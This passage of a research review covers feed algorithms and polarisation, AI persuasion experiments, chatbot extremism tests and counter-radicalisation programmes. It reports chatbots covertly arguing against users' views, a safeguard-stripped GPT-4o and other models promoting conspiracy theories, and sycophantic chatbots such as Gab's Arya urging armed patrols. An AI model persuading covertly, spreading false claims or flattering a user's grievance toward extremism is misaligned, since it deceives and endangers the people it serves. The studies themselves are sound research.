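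*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* attributes the disagreement between studies mainly to their methods. Some audits use automated accounts with no viewing history, so they may miss what YouTube recommends to someone who has already watched many angry videos. Studies of real users can't separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices. A compromise is to train an automated account by having it watch videos of one political slant, and then record what YouTube recommends.

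Even so, data on real users help to show how many people follow recommendations into more extreme videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), extremist channels accounted for 0.5% of views, and a milder category of "alternative" channels for 3%. People watching other kinds of video saw few recommendations for either, and almost never followed them. On extremist videos, 54% of the recommendations were for other extremist or alternative videos. Viewers favoured these videos, which made up 74% of the recommendations they followed. Most people watching extremist videos had arrived through subscriptions or links from elsewhere, and they tended to already feel strong racial or gender resentment.

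This makes the rabbit hole an unlikely explanation for most people's views. It may still explain a few cases of radicalisation, since violent extremists are so rare that a study of ordinary viewers could easily include none. Most of the evidence against the rabbit hole dates from 2019 or later, so it can't establish what the algorithm was doing when Tufekci wrote.

An algorithm can favour extreme material without anyone intending it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple news site that ranks articles by popularity. A click adds 1 point to an article's score, and a "highlight" after the click, which stands for a like or a share, adds another η points. At η = 100, the highest value they simulated, a reader who clicks and highlights adds as many points as 101 readers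 who only click. Because people with extreme views highlighted more, the articles they liked rose to the top, where moderate readers were more likely to click on them.

The team then tested two versions of the site on human participants. One gave highlights a large reward and ranked articles separately for left, centre and right, while the other did neither. People chose more extreme articles on the first version, and the choices of left- and right-leaning readers were further apart. But the team measured what people chose to read, not what they believed afterwards.

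### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested whether feeds affect beliefs. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the team detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Other experiments in the project hid reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changed political attitudes either.

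Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that a feed algorithm could have changed people's political views even if removing it has no effect. Suppose the algorithm made Lena more conservative during her first year on Facebook. If the change lasted, taking the algorithm away ten years later wouldn't reverse it. Finding no effect from its removal therefore wouldn't justify the conclusion many people drew, that feed algorithms don't affect political views.

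### Switching the algorithm on

To test this, researchers need people who are not yet using the algorithm. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed, the default, and a chronological "Following" feed. Working without X's involvement, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

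The random assignment produced four groups. The table shows their average answers at the end.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
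| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations further to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

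Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. On the same index, people who moved to the chronological feed differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from those who kept the algorithm, if anything in the conservative direction. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so a small sample can't explain the result. The published figures imply a margin of error from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a shift back to the left as large as the shift to the right in the other half.

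Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The experiment didn't measure values. Commenting on the experiment in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller says that media typically affect which issues people find important and are less likely to affect values or party loyalty.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, accepts that the effects are small by the usual conventions. But she points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). The overall shift is nearly as large as the 0.15 standard deviation gap between members of Congress who had lived through a recession when young and their colleagues. That gap was still there decades after the recession,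 but nobody knows how long the feed's effect lasts.

Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure. If this is right, the algorithm moved Republicans further from Democrats on the issues without increasing affective polarisation, which is how much each side dislikes the other.

### Why the effect might last

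A smaller group of participants installed a browser extension that recorded the posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, where liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one. The feeds differed more in their sources than in their politics. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

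In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks* (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, says the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more conservative posts from that of seeing less journalism. It also can't show whether X favoured conservative posts on purpose or promoted whatever kept people on the site. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

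Gauthier and colleagues think the effect can outlast the algorithm because people follow accounts they discover through it. With permission, the team checked the accounts of participants who began on the chronological feed. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. If the switchers had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 9 percentage points higher than in the stayers' feeds, though the margin of error is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points. By contrast, people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before. Zhuravskaya calls this asymmetry a "ratchet effect".

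The explanation also fits experiments in which people left a platform, since leaving removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. People who temporarily gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, people who left reported fewer votes for Trump on balance, though the difference fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave a platform also lose everything else on it, and they may fill the time with other news.

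New follows probably can't account for the whole shift in opinion. Only about 4 in every 100 switchers followed a conservative account because they switched, while about 7 in every 100 turned against Zelensky. The first figure misses anyone who already followed one conservative account and added others. Even so, part of the effect probably came from posts that the algorithm inserted directly. Those posts would disappear if the algorithm were turned off, so the lasting effect could well be smaller than 0.12 standard deviations.

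### Nobody switched on and then off

No one in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the result for switching it off comes from 3,759 who had been using the algorithm. The ratchet is therefore inferred from two different groups, though some reports describe it as directly observed. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), says the effects persist after users "return to a chronological feed". The media researcher Timothy Graham writes that the new follows endured after people switched back.

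People who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to what they see. In this sample they were slightly older and more likely to be white, have a degree and use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that they couldn't match the groups on traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Belén Laspra, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), raises the same problem.

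If the algorithm has little effect on people who are happy to use it, switching it off would change nothing, as the experiment found. The chronological users' new opinions might also fade within weeks if they returned to the chronological feed. The experiment can't distinguish this combination from a ratchet, in which the algorithm changes people's opinions and switching it off doesn't change them back.

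The table gives the ratchet some support. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the people who had switched to it gave almost the same answers as those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had once moved the long-term users by a similar amount and they had stayed there, but the long-term users may always have been a little more conservative. If the algorithm did cause the similarity, most of its effect seems to come early, because the long-term users were no further to the right than people who had used it for seven weeks.

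Celia Díaz Catalán, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says it is unknown whether the algorithm's effect on opinions lasts in the long term, and Zhuravskaya agrees that the existing experiment can't show how long it lasts. A better experiment would move users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, return a random half of them to their old feed, and survey everyone again several months later. If the effect persists after people stop using the algorithm, those who returned should keep most of their new opinions. Asking some of them to unfollow the accounts they had added would show whether those accounts were responsible for the persistence.

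Drop-outs are a smaller concern. Möller points out that people who had to change feeds were more likely to leave the study, but the difference (22.7% versus 20.9%) could be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues also checked whether drop-outs could explain the results and concluded they could not.

It is less clear whether the results apply to X today. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the company has since published the code behind its feed, which now depends largely on AI. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that the "For you" feed still contained more right-leaning material than the "Following" feed, along with 39% more toxic posts and 32% more polarising ones. However, the audit did not measure how the feed affected anyone's opinions.

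### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Attempts to redesign feeds have mostly aimed to reduce affective polarisation, which X's own algorithm did not measurably change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one such redesign on 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising.

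After three days with no changes, the extension spent seven days either moving these posts far down people's feeds or adding more of them. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. While using the feed, people who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and sad, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

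These two effects are about the same size, even though one version of the extension removed about 15 of the roughly 17 polarising posts that participants normally saw each day, and the other added only about 4. Either adding a post does more harm than removing one does good, or the estimates are too imprecise to compare. The second explanation is quite possible, because both estimates have margins of error of about 2 degrees either way.

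The team surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it couldn't tell whether the warmer feelings lasted. A much longer experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X, and analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to the ordinary feeds or to one of five redesigned "rankers":

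- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
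- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, and were the only two with individually significant effects in the statistical sense.

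Only three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance changed significantly. One was polarisation. People also spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. There was no detectable change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, mental health or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

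If the rankers had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result by luck. The polarisation result is more believable than that suggests, because all five rankers shifted polarisation in the same direction and two earlier experiments had also found reductions. One was Piccardi and colleagues' test. In the other, Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics, which reduced polarisation by about 1 degree. Bail's Twitter experiment, by contrast, backfired among Republicans. One possible reason is that news outlets provoke people less than politicians do. Another is that Bail measured people's positions on issues rather than their feelings about the other party.

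Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to that of Piccardi and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is the change in people's warmth towards the other party. Stray's 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Some of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees. Still, people in Stray's study had used the redesigned feeds for months, so the effect didn't depend on novelty.

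### How much is there to undo?

Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or roughly 24 degrees in all. An improvement of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of that growth. The rise began long before social media existed, so feeds can't have caused all of it, and a better feed shouldn't be expected to reverse all of it. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods produced a larger average improvement, of 5.4 degrees. Most of those methods were one-off exercises whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can keep a redesigned feed running indefinitely.

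It is harder to say whether a redesigned feed could reverse the shift in opinions on X, because none of the redesign experiments tested whether people who had moved to the right under X's algorithm would move back. The effect sizes are also hard to compare, since X's algorithm shifted opinions on issues by 0.12 standard deviations, while the five rankers reduced dislike of the other party by 0.027. Someone could feel warmer towards Democrats and still think that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable.

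A redesigned feed might still succeed where a chronological one failed. If Lena follows a dozen activists, a chronological feed will keep showing her their posts, whereas a redesigned feed can rank those posts lower or replace them. Whether it should, given that she chose to follow those accounts, is a separate question.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed every feed, because people who see fewer hostile posts also share fewer of them, and because politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) supports part of this argument with a model in which a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less segregated, an effect that experiments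 on individuals would miss. Stray and colleagues also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading.

But a platform-wide change that brought opponents into more contact could do harm if enough people recoil from views they dislike, as in Araújo's model. To find out, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole towns or regions at once, so that people's friends and local politicians used the new feed too, and compare them with places that kept the old feed.

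## How far can persuasion, by people or by AI, change what someone values?

A feed changes opinions as a side effect of choosing what people see. Campaigners try to change them on purpose but rarely succeed. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments in which American campaigns had written to, phoned or visited some voters and not others. Their best estimate of the average effect on choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

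A slower method called *deep canvassing* does somewhat better. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging, and tells a story in return. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported that these conversations reduced voters' hostility to unauthorised immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted at least four months. Conversations that used only arguments had no effect.

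Brief exercises on a screen can look more powerful. In 2024 Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 of them on about 32,000 Americans, and 23 reduced hostility to the other party. But participants answered the questions straight after the exercise, when its message was fresh and nobody had yet argued back. If most people's views are settled, as the panel surveys suggest, much of the change will fade, and a study that ended the same day could not measure that.

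### What makes AI persuasive

Conversations with AI have large immediate effects on people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average version of the AI moved them 9.4 points further towards it than a control group. The team estimated that a version combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

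Facts and evidence mattered most. A model told to provide them was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Telling models to imitate deep canvassing made them less persuasive, so either the method depends on a human listener or the models did it badly. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Training could make models more persuasive. The team built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade the person most, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

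However, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model instructed to invent evidence was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many more claims may get a larger share of them wrong.

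The number of claims also helps explain why AI persuades better than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited human persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), offered them cash prizes, and had them argue by text message on the same issues as the AI.

| Persuader | Average effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
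| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

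### How much is left months later

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team resurveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

The effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but 14% of the AI's effect was left after five months or more. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. Still, it suggests that most of the change was temporary, as in the settled dispositions model, and that a small part was lasting.

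AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. In a comparison with human persuaders, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When they could donate again about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

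### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

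This covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. That conversation shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

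The main problem was that the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people using the covert version never saw a mention, even after the team added an economics news story and suggested economic topics. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068. Covert mentions were also short, typically about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

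Timing also explains some of the gap. The team measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. The estimated effect of encountering the arguments was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours. They were not a random group, but the figure fits the rapid fading in the other studies.

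A determined company could go further by training its model to persuade, instead of only changing the instructions, and by continuing for years, but it would run a greater risk of being caught. Even when the instructions were restrained, participants rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could also detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

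A feed can show people subjects they haven't raised themselves. X's algorithm shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks, more than three times the chatbot's effect, though on different questions.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Beliefs about facts may be easier to change for good than opinions about policy. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had an AI respond to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

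Researchers had often assumed that such beliefs meet psychological needs and that evidence hardly affects them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,193 people by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI was about as persuasive when participants knew that it would try to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it was told to inform rather than persuade. Only removing its facts and arguments greatly weakened the effect.

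A single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked, without any conversation. In the 2025 study of political issues, however, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. One likely reason is that the conversations could address each person's own reasons, which the written messages did not.

Other trials have found smaller effects. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the original experiments. The conversations also may not make people harder to fool in general. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk while those theories were still spreading. But on average, the conversations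 did not make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. They lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by only two or three points, which may have been due to chance.

Perhaps these changes last because someone who learns that their main piece of evidence is false has no other reason to return to their old belief. Opinions on policy may drift back because people still have other reasons to hold them. Someone's party, friends and values may all support their original view on immigration, for example. No experiment has tested this explanation. It would be rash to expect the same success with violent extremists, who may lose friends and reputation if they change their minds.

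### None of this measures values

The AI experiments measured attitudes to policies, beliefs about facts, and actions such as donating. None of them gave people a values questionnaire like Schwartz's. If a chatbot changes Lena's mind about a tax on air fares by telling her it would not cut emissions, she still cares about nature as much as before.

Values are probably harder to change in this way. People hold them more firmly than attitudes, and even the attitudes mostly returned to where they started. Facts also seem to account for most of the persuasion in these conversations, and they bear more directly on whether a policy will work than on how much nature should matter compared with comfort.

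Slow influence from many directions remains possible. Bardi and Goodwin expect values to change when repeated events push them the same way, and a chatbot that someone consults every day about work, family and money could do this without ever mentioning values. The eight-week experiment found no sign of an effect building up, but it covered only one policy, and most participants saw very few arguments. To test for slow influence, researchers would need to give people chatbots with different outlooks for a year or more and measure the users' values before, during and well after that period.

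### When a chatbot agrees with a grievance

A chatbot may strengthen an extreme view just by agreeing with it, even without instructions to persuade. Researchers call this tendency to agree *sycophancy*. Suppose Jonas, who has lost his job, tells a chatbot that the airlines have ruined his life. A friend might remind him that he hated the job, or get bored and change the subject. A sycophantic chatbot agrees, gives him new reasons for his belief, and asks him to go on. He may take this as a second opinion, though it mostly repeats his own. He then states the view more strongly, and the chatbot agrees again.

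In Kruglanski's terms, the chatbot would be supplying the narrative and part of what the network provides, since it rewards Jonas for his views with attention and approval. Outsiders can object to what someone says on a forum, but not in a private conversation with a chatbot. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a report by the extremism research organisation ISD, argues that this privacy is part of the risk.

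ISD's analysts tested chatbots by posing as such users. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. After several messages about crime by migrants, Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, recommended buying guns and forming a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, at first defended feminism against a user's complaints, but it gradually gave way and after ten exchanges said it would no longer defend feminism.

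The Christchurch Call Foundation has built a more systematic test, the Elevate benchmark. The foundation supports an agreement between governments and technology companies that was made after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that most safety work on extremism concerns practical help, such as help with planning an attack or making propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when someone's motivation to do harm is still developing.

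The foundation and its partner, Digital Public Square, tested 11 chatbots. In some scenarios, a simulated user looks for information about extremism, and the chatbot should recognise when to withhold it. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the test uses long conversations because safeguards can break down as a conversation goes on. Experts, including people who have helped others leave violent movements, checked that the scenarios were realistic.

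A chatbot fails a scenario on Elevate if most of the judges fail its reply. Rice says the judges often disagreed, because it is much harder to say what counts as harm when someone is venting than when they ask how to build a bomb. A different panel might therefore judge the same reply differently.

One test may also not suit every kind of extremist. The foundation worked with the research network VOX-Pol on a report about how four groups use AI: jihadists, the violent far right, violent misogynists, and networks that pursue violence for its own sake. VOX-Pol (2026) says the report argues against using the same evaluations for every group. Two of the researchers, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), add in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that general safeguards look for obvious names, slogans and requests, and so miss material that relies on a group's own symbols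 and language. They want developers to test for each group separately and publish the results.

### From a bad reply to a changed person

These tests show what a chatbot will write, but not how its words affect a reader. A simulated user keeps going for as long as the script requires, while a real user might laugh at the advice, close the window or mention it to someone else. They might also already have held the view so firmly that the chatbot's agreement made no difference.

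The tests also don't show how often such conversations happen. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in September 2026, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% on elections or voting. Conversations that feed an extremist grievance are presumably much rarer. But more than a billion people use AI, so even a tiny share of conversations could involve many people. An average over ordinary users would also hide the few who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

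An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could recruit people with a mild grievance, randomly assign them a chatbot that either agrees with them or gently questions them, and survey them again weeks later. They would have to keep the grievances mild and talk to participants afterwards, which would limit what they could learn about violence.

### The same tool with opposite aims

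*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, is the closest so far to such an experiment. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the team had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With its safeguards in place, GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

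When the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply to 4.6 points, while its power to weaken them stayed at 11.0. Sometimes it tried to support a theory with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. The remaining 4.6 points are still a concern, because an AI can mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

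Developers' choices also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. The AI was more likely to produce very large changes when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing against a theory also had much more effect on what people said they would post online. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

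The researchers made those corrections minutes after the deception, as ethics required, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, especially if the company, campaign or extremist group that wrote the chatbot's instructions wanted the false belief to last.

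## Do programmes against radicalisation work?

Nobody has good evidence on whether programmes against radicalisation prevent violence. Researchers usually sort the programmes into three levels borrowed from public health. *Primary* prevention is for the general population, and includes school lessons and advertising campaigns. It might reach Jonas while he is only annoyed about cancelled flights. *Secondary* prevention is for people who seem to be at risk, such as Jonas after he tells a colleague that airline staff deserve violence. *Tertiary* prevention is for people who already belong to a violent group or have been convicted of terrorism.

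The programmes also differ in what they try to change. *Deradicalisation* means giving up extremist beliefs, while *disengagement* means giving up extremist activity, and either can happen without the other. Kruglanski and colleagues (2014), in *Processes of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, quote interviews with former members of ETA, a Basque separatist group that used terrorism. One had a religious conversion in prison and repented of his time in the group. Another disengaged without deradicalising. He said his view of the armed struggle hadn't changed at all, but he had given it three years of his life and done his share.

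### From referral to exit

Many secondary and tertiary programmes use *case management*, an approach from social work and health care that tailors help to the individual. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, describe six stages: identification, assessment, planning, delivery, monitoring and exit.

Suppose Jonas's colleague reports him. In the United Kingdom, the report might lead to Channel, the government's main programme for people at risk. Staff first screen out mistaken referrals and people the police are already investigating. Channel received 6,406 referrals in the year to March 2022, and only 23% of them reached a formal assessment by a multi-agency panel. If Jonas's case gets that far, the panel's members share what they know about him. In some countries this happens without the person's knowledge.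 The panel may decide that he is a risk, or that he has a different problem, such as depression, which another service should treat.

A case manager then draws up a plan, which might give Jonas job training, counselling and a mentor. Dutch programmes can choose from up to 50 kinds of support. At EXIT Sweden, former clients can become coaches. Staff revise the plan as his life changes. They close the case when he has met the plan's goals or, in some countries, when nothing worrying has happened for a while. Some programmes stay in touch afterwards.

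Much of this work depends on judgement, and Lewis and colleagues found little agreement on how to interpret a change in a client. They also found that some staff were reluctant to close cases. This is understandable, because a few people have carried out attacks after enrolling in such programmes. These failures lead to public inquiries, whereas nobody can identify an attack that a programme prevented.

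### Counter-narratives

A *counter-narrative* is a message that challenges the story an extremist group tells to justify violence. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) covers 19 studies that compared people who received such a message with people who did not. Twelve were randomised trials, and most participants were university or high-school students. The messages typically tried to weaken a hostile view of another group, often by presenting a member who defied the stereotype.

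Overall, the messages had a small effect on risk factors for radicalisation. People became less hostile to the other group and less inclined to favour their own, but the messages didn't clearly reduce their feeling that the other group threatened their values or way of life. Asking people to produce their own counter-arguments worked, while simple persuasion had no significant effect.

The messages' effect on people's willingness to use violence is less clear. A heading in the review's summary reads "no effect on intent to act violently", but the evidence is described as inconclusive in the text below it. A programme has been shown not to work only if a study good enough to detect a useful effect has looked for one and found nothing. Few studies of counter-narratives measured violent intent, so it is more accurate to say that counter-narratives have not been shown to reduce it. Students are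 also poor subjects for this question, because so few of them intend violence to begin with that a message has little room to make a difference.

The evidence for campaigns outside the laboratory is even weaker. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, found 30 reports on 25 campaigns, 21 of which were aimed only at Islamist or jihadist extremism. They rated one report as high quality, eight as moderate and 21 as low. Some campaigns reported good results, such as viewers feeling better able to challenge extremism among their friends. But most judged their success by figures such as views and comments, and a video can get many views without reaching anyone likely to join a violent group.

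In their summary, *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, Reed, Glazzard and Treacy point out that none of the 30 reports measured whether anyone's behaviour changed. They also suspect that many more campaigns have run without an evaluation, or with an unpublished one. If sponsors are more willing to publish good news, the published results will make the campaigns look better than they were. Encouragingly, four of the evaluations were randomised trials, all done after 2020.

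### Help for individuals

Lewis and colleagues looked for randomised trials of case management, or other studies with a sound comparison group, and found none. They found 47 studies of how programmes are run. These suggest that programmes run better when agencies work well together, staff know the subject and clients trust them, and that political pressure and too much attention to risk hinder the work. These findings are useful to a manager, but a well-run programme could still have no effect on its clients. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025), a later article on the same review, again concludes that the effectiveness of case management is poorly understood.

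A December 2025 review of programmes for young people up to the age of 19 found only slightly more evidence. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, identified 29 studies, but only one, by Kolbe in 2019, provided evidence about effectiveness. Kolbe compared young people who attended a group programme with others who also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those with the extra support. But the confidence interval runs from 10% to 96% lower, and the reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. Because everyone in the study attended the group programme, it also can't show whether that programme worked. The reviewers add that the lack of evidence doesn't mean that existing programmes are ineffective, or that prosecuting young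 people would work better.

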